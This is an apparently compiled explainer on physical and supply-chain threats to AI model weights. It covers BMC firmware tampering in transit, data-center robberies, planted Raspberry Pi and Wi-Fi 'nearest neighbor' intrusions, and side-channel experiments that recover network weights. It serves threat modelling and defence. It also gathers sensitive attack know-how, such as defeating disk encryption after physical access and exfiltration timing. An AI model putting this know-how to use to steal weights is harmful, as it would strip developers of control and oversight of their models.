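# Physical, Close-Access and Hardware Supply-Chain Attacks in AI Security Threat Models

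## What physical and supply-chain attacks on AI hardware are

Physical and hardware supply-chain attacks on AI systems are attempts to steal a trained model by getting close to the machines that run it, or by altering those machines before their owner installs them. Attackers usually want the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. These attacks include break-ins, planted devices, probes on running servers, intercepted shipments and chips altered at the factory. Attacks carried out only over a network, such as guessing a password, are not included, though many physical attacks also end in digital theft.

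Much of the appeal of stealing a model is that the thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to run a model for a thousand tokens (fragments of words).

RAND defines an attack vector as a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to obtaining a model's weights. Stealing a decryption key can qualify, even though the key alone doesn't provide the weights. RAND compiled 38 vectors from published work and expert interviews and rated how feasible each is for attackers ranging from amateurs to leading states.

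### Where the weights are

A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and RAND put the largest models of 2024 in the terabyte range. The weights are stored in files, either on drives inside the server or on a storage system that many servers share. When an operator starts the model, the server reads the files and loads them into the memory of its accelerators, usually by way of main memory (the working memory of its ordinary processors). Accelerators are the specialized chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic. A model of that size does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so the operator spreads it over several.

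A drive keeps its contents when the power is off, so a thief can remove it and read the data later unless the data is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere. Main memory and accelerator memory lose their contents soon after the power is cut, so an attacker has more reason to target a running machine. Accelerators ordinarily compute on unencrypted weights unless the operator uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that encrypts and isolates data during processing. RAND cites LeftoverLocals as an example of this exposure. The flaw, disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program on the same machine read private GPU memory, possibly including weights.

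Many of the people RAND consulted thought it infeasible to extract a whole model through faint signals such as power draw or radio emissions, because models are large and these channels carry so little data. A modern encryption key, however, is commonly 32 bytes long. An attacker limited to these channels will therefore look for the key or a password, and then use it to fetch or decrypt the weights by another route.

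### Server parts with their own firmware

A server contains many small computers besides its main processors. They run firmware, which the US standards institute NIST defines as software that controls a device's hardware at a low level and stays in the device's own memory when the power is off (*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). In NIST's draft *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, Regenscheid (2017) wrote that some systems contain "tens or hundreds" of programmable microcontrollers. Regenscheid also warned that storage controllers, network controllers and graphics processors are highly privileged, so malicious code in them can undermine higher-level software.

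AI servers fit that description. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists separate firmware versions for parts of the DGX B200, a GPU server. These parts include the system BIOS (the code that starts the machine), the security chips called roots of trust, two kinds of programmable logic chip, six power supplies and the switches that carry data between processors and GPUs. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* adds the GPUs, the chips that link them and a management controller for the GPU tray. Network cards also have their own firmware, as NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6* shows, and so do the data drives in a comparable server from Cisco. Several of these parts come from other companies. Delta and LiteOn make power supplies for the DGX B200, and Broadcom makes the switches. Each part therefore passes through its own series of suppliers and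 shipments before it reaches the server maker.

The most important part here is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. CISA (2023), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, says the BMC operates separately from the operating system and works even when the server is shut down. NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers can use the BMC's firmware to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools.

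NVIDIA researchers tested how far that control extends and reported the results in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. They examined BMC firmware widely used in data centers, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. Once they controlled the BMC, they changed the main computer's startup settings and got into its operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned startup code, was already off on that machine, but the researchers confirmed that they could also turn it off through the BMC. Because they started from software flaws, their work shows what an attacker can do after gaining control of a BMC, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to plant altered firmware in one.

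A buyer's main technical check against such tampering is attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the code and configuration it is running. The buyer compares this report with the manufacturer's published values. The check covers only the parts included in the report, and a report on the main processor's startup code may leave out the BMC or a drive.

### Who holds a server, from design to disposal

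No single company controls a server throughout its life. NVIDIA designs its chips but relies heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, which Henry Fund (2025), a university investment fund, lists as a risk to NVIDIA's business. NVIDIA then sells to direct customers that include distributors and contract manufacturers, according to its *Segment Information*. It estimated that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. These figures track revenue rather than shipments, but they indicate how often another company stands between the chip designer and the eventual user.

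| Stage | What happens | Who usually holds the hardware | Are weights present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers draw the circuits and write early firmware | Chip designer | No |
| Fabrication | A foundry makes the chips | Foundry and packaging firms | No |
| Assembly | A manufacturer joins boards, drives and power supplies and loads firmware | Server maker or its contractor | No |
| Freight | Carriers and warehouses move the server | Freight company, sometimes customs | No |
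| Installation | Technicians rack and connect the server | Data center operator or installer | Only once the operator loads them |
| Operation | The server trains or runs models | Data center operator | Yes |
| Repair | Technicians replace parts | Operator, with a service company | Possibly, including on removed drives |
| Disposal | The operator retires equipment | Recycler or waste contractor | Possibly, on drives |

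The operator may be the AI developer or a cloud company that rents out the machines. A developer that rents machines owns the weights but never has physical possession of the hardware.

Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide, that organizations typically accept a delivered device's integrity and provenance without technical verification. By integrity they mean that the device is genuine and that every change to it was authorized and expected. Provenance is the device's full history, including changes to its components.

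Repairs expose a server to the supply chain again after installation. Lenovo's *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, a guide to replacing the board that carries a server's GPUs, tells technicians that they may have to update firmware after a replacement. A server that passed every check on arrival can therefore later contain a part from a different shipment running different code.

### Four kinds of access

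An intruder, cleaner or employee inside the building can touch a running server while the model's weights are in its memory, but risks arrest.

Proximity is a weaker form of access. The attacker works from a neighboring office, a street or a parking lot, and either picks up signals that escape the equipment or exchanges data with a device that someone else planted. Both kinds of operation are commonly called "close access" because they need a person or device near the target, but not always inside the building.

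An attacker who gets hold of hardware in transit may have it for hours, away from the buyer's guards and cameras. A new server contains no model weights, so the attacker has to add an implant that will be useful after the server is installed. Taking hardware between sender and buyer, altering it and sending it on is called interdiction.

An attack can also happen even earlier, during design or manufacture, when someone at a chip designer, factory or firmware supplier alters the product. One change can reach many buyers, which makes the attack powerful but hard to aim at a single AI developer. Each additional altered unit also increases the chance that someone will notice.

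The US Defense Department uses an older classification, and DoD Cyber Exchange lists passive, active, insider, close-in and distribution attacks among the classes the department's security staff should know. "Close-in" usually covers both presence and proximity, and "distribution" usually covers tampering both in transit and at the factory. Separating these four cases is more useful for hardware because different people have to stop each one: guards inside the building, whoever shields or patrols its surroundings, the freight company, and the supplier.

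Some cases are hard to classify. RAND counts maintenance visits as a route to direct physical access, even though the technician has permission to enter, because an attacker can use any service that reaches the room. If an honest technician installs a compromised part, the access came through the supply chain instead. RAND cites press reports about a mechanic in the Stuxnet operation, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, as an example of both physical access and compromised vendors.

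An attacker can obtain a discarded drive without breaking in. RAND also classes this as physical access and describes unwiped drives in the trash as an easy, low-risk opportunity. However, the drive is outside the operator's custody, as hardware in transit is, though it is leaving the operator instead of arriving. Unlike an intercepted new server, it may already hold the operator's data, but an encrypted drive is of little use to an attacker without the key.

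The malicious firmware update is harder to classify because the category depends on how the attacker got in, and different routes can leave the firmware in the same state. Administrators can install firmware through the BMC's network connection, as NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains, so an attacker with stolen credentials might remotely make the same change to a chip as someone with physical access. That is a network attack, whichever component it changes. If the attacker instead corrupts the update at the manufacturer and the operator installs it in good faith, it is a supply-chain attack. *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns* (Miller, 2013), a study from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, treats the supply chain as including both the physical flow of goods between companies and the flow of information and data.

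### Physical steps toward a digital harm

Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, has published terms for attacks that combine physical and cyber steps. *Requirements and Recommendations for a Physical Attack Characterization Framework* (McGrath, Scott and Slone, 2023) takes the term "attack path" from the Department of Homeland Security to mean the steps an adversary takes, or may take, to plan, prepare for and execute an attack. The "endpoint action" is the one step on that path that directly harms the target, and the attack is named for that step alone. An attack with a cyber endpoint action is therefore a cyber attack, even if earlier steps were physical, such as climbing a fence.

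A "physical-enabled cyber attack" is a cyber attack with at least one physical action in its path. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a burglar who breaks in and inserts a removable drive to put malware on a computer. The reverse is a cyber-enabled physical attack, such as sabotage using door codes obtained through a computer intrusion.

Most of the routes to model weights are physical-enabled cyber attacks, because the harmful step is copying data. The laboratory's categories fit these attacks imperfectly, since it wrote them to protect critical infrastructure. It describes the endpoint action as typically a matter of weapon and delivery method, which suits an explosion better than a silent copy that leaves the original intact. The theft of a drive containing unencrypted weights is also hard to classify, because the drive is taken physically but the harm is the loss of information.

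### The running example: a BMC altered in freight

A hypothetical case brings these terms together.

1. A manufacturer ships a server with genuine firmware to an AI data center.
2. While a freight company holds the server, an attacker replaces the BMC's firmware with an altered version and sends the shipment on.
3. The operator accepts the delivery without detecting the change and installs the server in a cluster, a group of connected machines that run AI models.
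4. The operator loads model weights, or gives the server credentials that can fetch them.
5. The altered BMC gives the attacker control of the server, and that control helps the attacker obtain the weights.

In Livermore's terms, this is a physical-enabled cyber attack, because physical tampering in the second step enables a digital theft. Miller's study would cover the attack only up to delivery, since it addresses malicious insertion during acquisition and maintenance but not later exploitation of the implant in a working system.

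Public evidence supports some steps better than others. In the third step, the operator accepts the machine without verifying it, which Boyens and colleagues describe as normal practice, at least in 2022. NVIDIA's experiment makes the move from BMC to server credible, though an unencrypted disk helped its researchers. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the site. The operator might install fresh firmware before using the machine, or attestation might cover the BMC and expose the change. The attacker also needs a way to communicate with the implant, which is difficult if the management network has no route to the outside.

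An attacker with an implant in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) still has to move a terabyte of weights out. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The implant may be more useful for capturing a credential or decryption key, while the attacker copies most of the data through another machine.

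## Breaking into data centers and offices

An attacker who cannot move a terabyte of data through a monitored network may try to carry it out of the building. At a data center, the intruder has to reach the site, pass its barriers, physically access the right equipment, and either take the data or plant something before leaving. An office break-in follows the same steps, but the intruder is more likely to get a laptop or a password than model weights.

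*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a guide from the US laboratory Sandia, distinguishes three tactics that intruders can use alone or together. Stealth means entering without setting off the detection system, deceit means using false identification or authorization, and force means openly overpowering the defenses. Seizure by a state deserves separate treatment, because soldiers acting on government orders need not fear the police response that a private site relies on.

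### Ways in

Intruders avoid detection by exploiting gaps in what a site's staff and sensors can notice. In 2005, someone cut through a wall at night to get into a Chicago data center owned by the web-hosting company C I Host. The cutting may have taken seven hours, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*. The company added overnight staff only afterwards.

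Electronic locks and security cameras can have software flaws. RAND cites researchers at the security firm F-Secure who exploited a flaw in a hotel lock system to create master keys, and activists who gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras. The activists did not use the cameras for a burglary, but RAND notes that such access could reveal blind spots or let an intruder switch cameras off. The lock research concerned hotels, so it does not show how often data center locks would fail.

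In December 2007, robbers dressed as police got into a Verizon Business data center in London's King's Cross. The Register (2007) reported that three to five men told staff they were investigating reports of people on the roof, then tied the staff up and took motherboards and other hardware. The robbers talked their way past the site's uniformed guards, according to Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007). The equipment was worth more than $4 million. The Register's *Data centre looted in multimillion pound overnight heist* (2007) noted that early accounts suggested the gang took no data.

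Intruders can also use disguises to collect information covertly. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and installed keyloggers, which record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The same approach in an AI developer's office could capture the credentials of someone with access to the model weights.

Robbers used force at C I Host's Chicago site in October 2007, though accounts of the entry conflict. The chief executive told ITBusiness.ca that two masked men lowered a fire escape with a hook, waited for the only employee on duty and beat him. They then opened the door with his badge and PIN and made him scan his finger. An outside security guard was away from his post. *Datacenter Robbed for the Fourth Time in Two Years*, a Slashdot post by mariushm, quotes the company's first letter to customers, which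 instead described intruders cutting through reinforced walls with a power saw. According to RAND's summary, the attackers incapacitated a guard. If the chief executive's version is right, three checks at the door gave little more protection than one, because one hostage could pass all three.

The robbers held the employee for two hours. In *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, Miller (2007) reported that a company lawyer said the robbers probably knew the building's layout and the company's operations. Miller put the loss at $15,000. The chief executive later estimated that the equipment would cost $50,000 to $100,000 new.

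Colocation sites, where several companies rent space for their servers, can also be broken into by people who know the building from earlier business there. Data Center Knowledge's *Verizon Colo Theft in Denmark* reports that a former customer entered Verizon's space without authorization and removed equipment that creditors had seized. Verizon said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

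The clearest case of state seizure is in Myanmar, where soldiers with rifles and wire cutters raided data centers in Yangon and other cities on February 1, 2021, the day of the military coup. The Japan Times (2021) reported that they ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and that they cut wires without knowing what they were severing. The soldiers wanted to disconnect the country and had no apparent interest in copying data, but they could have used the same threats to make technicians unlock systems.

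### Detection, delay and response

Whitehead and colleagues analyze an intrusion as a race between the intruders and the people who have to stop them. Detection, one of the three functions of protection, requires a sensor or a person to notice something, an alarm to reach an operator, and the operator to judge it genuine, so a dismissed alarm does not count as detection. In King's Cross, the staff saw the intruders immediately but took them for police. The real police got the call just after ten, roughly an hour after the gang appeared in the area.

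Barriers and locks delay the intruder. Response consists of interruption and neutralization. Interruption occurs when enough guards reach the right place to stop the intruder's progress. Neutralization occurs when they capture the intruder, defeat the intruder by force or make the intruder flee.

Delaying an intruder before anyone has detected them does not help responders, because nobody has set out yet. If the wall at C I Host did take seven hours to breach in 2005, that was longer than any plausible police response time, and the burglar still got through.

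The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose guards need nine minutes to reach the server hall after a confirmed alarm, and an intruder follows this path:

| Step | Time needed | Time left when the step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the fence | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Open the outer door | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Open the server hall door | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Remove a drive | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
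| Leave the site | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

If an operator confirms an alarm when the intruder starts on the outer door, ten minutes remain and the guards arrive with one minute to spare. If the first alarm comes from the server hall door, six minutes remain and the guards arrive three minutes too late. In the second case, strengthening the hall door to add four minutes would give the guards enough time, because ten minutes would remain after the alarm. Extra delay at the outer door, however long, would not help because it would come before the alarm.

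Whitehead and colleagues define the critical detection point as the last point at which detection still leaves enough time to respond. In the example, it is the outer door. The probability of interruption, P(interruption), is the chance that the site detects the intruder by that point. Suppose the fence sensor detects half of all intruders and the outer door sensor detects 80% of those who reach it undetected. The chance that both sensors miss an intruder is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, so P(interruption) is 90%. Even a perfect alarm on the hall door would not raise P(interruption), because the intruder reaches that door after the critical detection point.

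Guards who arrive in time may still lose, so the overall measure multiplies two probabilities:

**P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)**

If the guards win 80% of confrontations, P(effective) is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the site fails against 28% of such attacks. Neutralization was a weak point at C I Host. After the robbery, the company trained its staff to cooperate fully with intruders, and its chief executive doubted that even an armed guard could have stopped the robbers.

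An insider can start partway along the path. An employee already in the server hall has legitimately passed the fence and both doors, which leaves three minutes in the example and no useful alarm. Whitehead and colleagues suggest requiring two people in critical areas can help, provided the second person has a reliable way to raise the alarm. John Watters, a security executive interviewed by ITBusiness.ca, wanted sites to connect door records with computer records. Someone who swipes into a data center but never logs in may be doing something unusual, and a company that keeps the two records separate may never notice.

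The model needs some adjustment when the target is information. Whitehead and colleagues trace a thief's path both into and out of the site, because stolen nuclear material has to be carried out. The same is true of a stolen drive, but an intruder who plants a device has nothing to carry out. Recovery also matters less for information than for nuclear material, because a drive recovered a day after the theft may already have been copied.

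### Carrying out a terabyte

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes. Either fits on a pocket-sized solid-state drive.

Limiting how much data can leave a developer's network can be very effective against a remote attacker. At one megabit per second, sending a terabyte takes about 93 days. A person who carries the same terabyte out on a drive in half an hour moves it at an average of about 4.4 gigabits per second. The network limit has no effect on this theft because the data never crosses the network boundary. Only physical measures apply, such as locked racks, alarms on missing drives and searches at the exit.

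Large storage systems often spread a file over many drives, even if it would fit on one, so a thief who takes a drive at random may get an unusable fraction of the model. The thief could instead copy the complete files from a running machine onto a portable drive, but that requires an account or some other way past the operating system. At one gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes almost 17 minutes. If copying replaced the one-minute drive removal in the example, an alarm at the server hall door would give the guards about 22 minutes to respond, and they would arrive in time.

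Disk encryption protects a running server much less than a removed drive, because the server has to decrypt the files to use them. An intruder who controls an authorized account on the server can read the weights. Stealing the whole server may also defeat the encryption if the machine stores its own key and unlocks the drives automatically at startup.

RAND adds that an intruder can obtain the password to encrypted data later. The intruder can copy an encrypted drive, use a hidden camera to film its owner typing the password, and then decrypt the copy. The intruder can also install a keylogger and wait for a legitimate user. RAND therefore concludes that encryption alone does not protect data from an attacker who has had physical access.

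The same reasoning applies to laptops, which are easier to reach than servers. Thieves took three laptops with payroll details of London's Metropolitan Police from the offices of the contractor LogicaCMG, and staff discovered the loss only when they arrived the next day, according to iTnews' *Police laptops' containing sensitive information stolen*. RAND reports that capable attackers also target devices in employees' homes, at airports and in hotel rooms. News outlets said that someone was believed to have copied the contents of US Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop during a trip to China in late 2007. Even if an AI developer's laptop holds no model weights, a thief may find saved credentials on it.

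An attacker who obtains discarded drives doesn't have to extract the data before guards respond. Wiping or shredding the drives prevents this, but a failed drive may no longer accept overwrite commands, even though a specialist could still recover some of its data. If the operator encrypted the drive from the start, destroying every copy of the key makes the remaining data unreadable. Encryption is therefore more useful at disposal than against an intruder at a running machine.

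### Hardware theft and military strikes in 2025 and 2026

Criminals now steal AI hardware for the value of the hardware itself. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that organized groups were hijacking AI supply chains and selling the equipment on foreign black markets. Cargo theft of all kinds totaled $725 million in 2025. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that officials in Cook County, which includes Chicago, recovered a trailer with about $1 million of data center equipment stolen in Jacksonville, Florida.

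Some of these thefts involve considerable planning. An executive at the freight-monitoring company Overhaul told TechSpot about a "coordinated assault" involving AI hardware, in which attackers reportedly rear-ended a vehicle. Investigators and people in the industry suspected that truck drivers had helped, but the cases remained unresolved. New equipment contains no weights, so these cases are evidence about criminals' ability to seize valuable servers but provide little evidence about data theft.

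Older thefts from working sites had a similar motive. Thieves broke into an unstaffed Vodafone exchange in Basingstoke, England, by ramming it with a van, and stole equipment, which cut phone service over a wide area, IEEE Spectrum reported. Others took £2 million of servers, routers and network cards from a BT exchange in Mayfair, London, according to ITPro's *BT victim of £2 million network exchange theft*. A server stolen while in use may hold data that a buyer could later find, even if the thief didn't want it.

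In March 2026, drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The company said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026) reported damage to building structures and power supplies, and further water damage from fire suppression.

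*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the attacks to Iran and reports that they were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a conflict. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the site's role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military ran some workloads on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for intelligence purposes, but it was not known whether the strikes affected them.

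A drone strike can stop a developer from using a model, but it doesn't give the attacker a copy. It also calls for different defenses than a break-in does. Kahn noted that fences, access controls and cameras protect against people on the ground, while an air strike can take a site offline by hitting the cooling equipment outside. The strikes show that a state may treat a commercial data center as a military target, which makes an attempt to capture one somewhat easier to imagine.

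### How far the cases support RAND's view

RAND considers physical entry feasible for states and says they have people trained to attack much harder targets than a data center. The public cases support this, at least for getting into the building. A few robbers in police uniforms emptied racks in King's Cross, so an intelligence service with forged papers and months to prepare could presumably get at least as far. RAND also argues that, where a site is easy to enter, capable attackers can anonymously hire local criminals at almost no risk to themselves.

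William DiBella, then president of the data center managers' association AFCOM, disagreed that the Chicago robbery pointed to a trend. He told ITBusiness.ca that most data centers were well hidden and secure. Yet Data Center Knowledge's *Another UK Colo Theft Hobbles* counted a break-in at Cable & Wireless in Watford as the fifth theft from a London-area colocation center since October 2006. Thieves evidently found such sites worth robbing more than once, although a cluster of thefts in one city does not give a rate for the industry.

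The evidence is weaker on what intruders can do once inside. The King's Cross and Chicago robbers could take whatever equipment looked valuable, while someone after model weights needs particular drives or access to a particular machine. A state would also usually want the theft to go unnoticed, since discovery invites retaliation. These were ordinary commercial sites in 2005 to 2008, and their defenses may be a poor guide to a leading AI developer's today. RAND's broader figure, that almost 12% of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches had some physical element, is also inconclusive, because the underlying definition of "physical" may differ from RAND's.

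Military takeover is most plausible where a government controls the territory, as in Myanmar. RAND warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. A foreign army would face enormous costs and probable retaliation. The operator would also see it coming and might have time to shut down the machines and destroy the keys.

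Secrecy makes the absence of state cases hard to interpret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Successful covert entries also leave little to report, so the public record probably overrepresents noisy robberies. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable explanation for the missing state cases, but outsiders cannot check it. A lack of known incidents is no reassurance to an operator either. Whitehead and colleagues caution against concluding that defenses have deterred attackers merely because nobody has tested them.

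The Stuxnet operation is the closest public example of a state getting someone to a well-guarded machine, although its purpose was sabotage. According to the press account that RAND cites, the planners set up several front companies to get one mechanic into Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. If that account is accurate, a determined state can get past strong physical defenses, but may need a long and expensive operation.

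## Planted devices and signals that leak from equipment

An intruder who gets into a building once can continue the theft after leaving. A small planted device can give remote attackers a lasting connection to the network, and a hidden sensor can record signals the equipment gives off as it works. If those signals or the target's Wi-Fi reach the street, the attacker may not need to enter the building.

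### What a planted device does

A planted device is usually a computer small enough to hide, with a connection to the target and a mobile-phone modem. Someone plugs it into a network socket, a USB port or a switch (the box that joins machines on a local network). The attacker then connects to it over the mobile network and works as if from inside the building. This connection bypasses the organization's firewall, which inspects traffic between the organization's network and the internet.

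Other devices attack a single computer. Some USB tools register as a keyboard and type commands, which works because computers ordinarily trust keyboards. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device to show how widely available some attack tools are.

Connecting a planted device to the network does not by itself give an attacker access to the model's weights. MITRE ATT&CK's *Hardware Additions* (2018), an entry in a public catalog of attackers' methods, recommends network access control, which admits only registered devices or those with a valid certificate. If the device gets past that check, internal firewalls may confine it to one part of the network, and the attacker still needs a login for the machines that store the model. The device also has to stay hidden until the attacker is finished.

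The modem gets around limits on outgoing internet traffic, as a drive carried out of the building would. At a steady 20 megabits per second, it could send a terabyte in a little over four and a half days. The files would still have to cross the internal network to reach the device, so an operator who watches for large internal transfers could notice them.

A modem can also connect an air-gapped network, one that its owner deliberately keeps off the internet. Such isolation is less reliable than it sounds. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks that had automated tests for it.

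### Devices planted in banks

The best-documented cases come from banks. In 2017 and 2018, thieves robbed at least eight banks in Eastern Europe in attacks that began with an unknown device on the local network. The Russian security company Kaspersky investigated the thefts, and its *DarkVishnya* (2018) put the losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

The robbers entered posing as couriers or job seekers and connected a device somewhere inconspicuous, such as a meeting room. The devices Kaspersky identified were cheap laptops, Raspberry Pis (bare computers about the size of a bank card) and Bash Bunnies (USB attack tools that look like flash drives). Some were in regional offices, occasionally in another country.

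From there the robbers had to break in much as any remote attacker would. They searched for open shared folders and servers, then guessed or intercepted logins for the computers that handled payments. Kaspersky told Dark Reading that when a firewall blocked the robbers, they could go through another computer in the bank that was already allowed through it. They took some of the money through fraudulent cash-machine withdrawals. Kaspersky did not say who the robbers were.

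The security team at a bank in Indonesia found a similar device, a Raspberry Pi connected to the switch behind a cash machine. *UNC2891* (2025), by the security company Group-IB, dates the device's first attempt to connect to February 4, 2024. The bank brought in Group-IB that July, so the device may have gone unnoticed for about five months. Group-IB could not determine how the attackers got in, because they had turned off command logging on the device.

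The attackers moved from this Raspberry Pi, which had a 4G modem, to a server that monitored the bank's network and could connect to almost every other server in the data center. They also put a backdoor on the mail server, which had its own internet connection. Group-IB found that they kept their access after the bank removed the Raspberry Pi. They were trying to reach the server that handles cash-machine transactions and forge withdrawal approvals, but the investigation disrupted the campaign before they succeeded.

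Group-IB calls the tactic unprecedented, although the DarkVishnya robbers had planted Raspberry Pis and used mobile modems about six years earlier. The attackers' history with the bank is more unusual. Group-IB attributes the intrusion with high confidence to a group that had already compromised more than 30 of the bank's systems, with traces going back to November 2017. The attackers may have used the device to regain access after the bank discovered the first intrusion in 2022.

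Both cases show that criminals with inexpensive equipment can gain a foothold inside a financial institution. They are weaker evidence about AI data centers, because visitors can get much closer to a meeting room or a cash machine than to a server hall. An AI developer's offices are more comparable, but a device planted there would be useful only if the attacker could reach the systems that hold the weights from the office network.

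### Wi-Fi attacks from a parking lot and from next door

An attacker can reach a wireless network without plugging anything in. On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence disrupted an operation by a team from Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*.

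Four Russian officers parked a rental car at the hotel next to the OPCW, with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the trunk and an antenna under a jacket on the rear shelf. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reported that the equipment was running when the Dutch intervened. The officers were traveling on diplomatic passports, and the Dutch escorted them out of the country.

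The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that the GRU sent such teams when its hackers had tried to break in remotely but could not capture a login, or when the accounts they captured lacked the necessary access. The officers traveled to the target, broke into Wi-Fi networks there, and then passed the access to colleagues in Russia.

The indictment alleges that two of the officers had succeeded at this in Lausanne in September 2016, when they compromised the Wi-Fi of a hotel hosting an anti-doping conference and, through it, a senior Canadian official's laptop and credentials. Other members of the conspiracy then used the credentials to get into the official's organization in Canada. Data from equipment the team abandoned in The Hague showed connections to the Lausanne hotel's network and to a hotel in Kuala Lumpur. These are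 accusations, but the recovered equipment is unusually direct evidence.

The Lausanne case may be more relevant to an AI developer. Strong protection at headquarters would not have helped much, because the attackers found an employee with useful credentials on a hotel network abroad.

The team in The Hague risked capture because its members had to be there in person. APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to the GRU, later found a way to attack a target's Wi-Fi without sending anyone nearby. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024 and lists its targets as organizations and individuals with expertise on Ukraine.

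The attackers tried common passwords against internet-facing services to find credentials that worked. They also hacked organizations near the target, moving from one to another until they found computers with both wired and wireless connections. They used such a computer's wireless connection to join the target's Wi-Fi with the stolen credentials. The security company Volexity uncovered the method during a month-and-a-half investigation for a customer in Washington, D.C., according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*.

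Volexity, quoted by SecurityWeek, compared the method to a close-access operation without the risk of being identified or detained. The comparison is fair because the attack depended on a device within radio range, but that device belonged to a neighbor and was already there, so guards and patrols would have seen nothing unusual. The Wi-Fi network itself has to provide the protection, for example by requiring a device certificate as well as a password.

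### Signals that equipment gives off

Wi-Fi equipment transmits on purpose, but all electronic equipment also gives off signals as a by-product of its work. These are called emanations, and an attack that infers secrets from them is a side-channel attack. The US government's name for the subject, TEMPEST, covers both the leaks and the protections against them. Information can escape in several forms:

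- **Power:** A chip draws slightly more current when more of its transistors switch, so its power use varies with the operations and data it is processing.
- **Electromagnetic:** Changing currents produce magnetic fields and radio waves, which a probe or antenna can pick up.
- **Acoustic:** Some components in power circuits vibrate as the load changes, and mechanical parts make sounds of their own.
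- **Optical:** Indicator lights can flicker with activity, and light from a screen can reflect off nearby surfaces.

For decades, intelligence agencies have used signals that leak from equipment. RAND dates American awareness of the problem to the Second World War, although the first unclassified paper on it did not appear until 1985. RAND also describes how the CIA studied the emanations of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Cipher machines are good targets because a small secret inside one can decrypt many messages.

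Malicious software can also make a computer leak data deliberately, through a covert channel. RAND cites demonstrations that sent data as ultrasound from a computer's internal speakers, as 6 GHz radio from a drive cable, and as a Wi-Fi signal from the memory bus. These methods can cross an air gap, but the attacker must already have code on the machine and a receiver within range. In the running example, an altered BMC with no network route to the outside might use such a channel to send a key to a device planted nearby.

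### Experiments on AI hardware

Researchers have used these signals to recover parts of AI models, mostly from small devices. They recover a weight by statistical comparison. A one-byte weight has 256 possible values, and each should produce a slightly different pattern of electrical activity for a known input. With enough recordings, the researchers can tell which value fits the recordings best.

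In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to electromagnetic signals from an ARM Cortex-M3, a microcontroller common in small devices such as wearables. They recovered the number and size of a network's layers, the functions its neurons used, and its weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extended weight recovery to the GPU of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for products such as robots and cameras. They targeted convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

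Other experiments recovered a model's structure but not its weights. *TPUXtract* used electromagnetic signals from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator, to identify the type and size of each layer. Its test models included ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. *Can One Hear the Shape of a Neural Network?* used a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics card's power cable to infer the order and dimensions of a network's layers.

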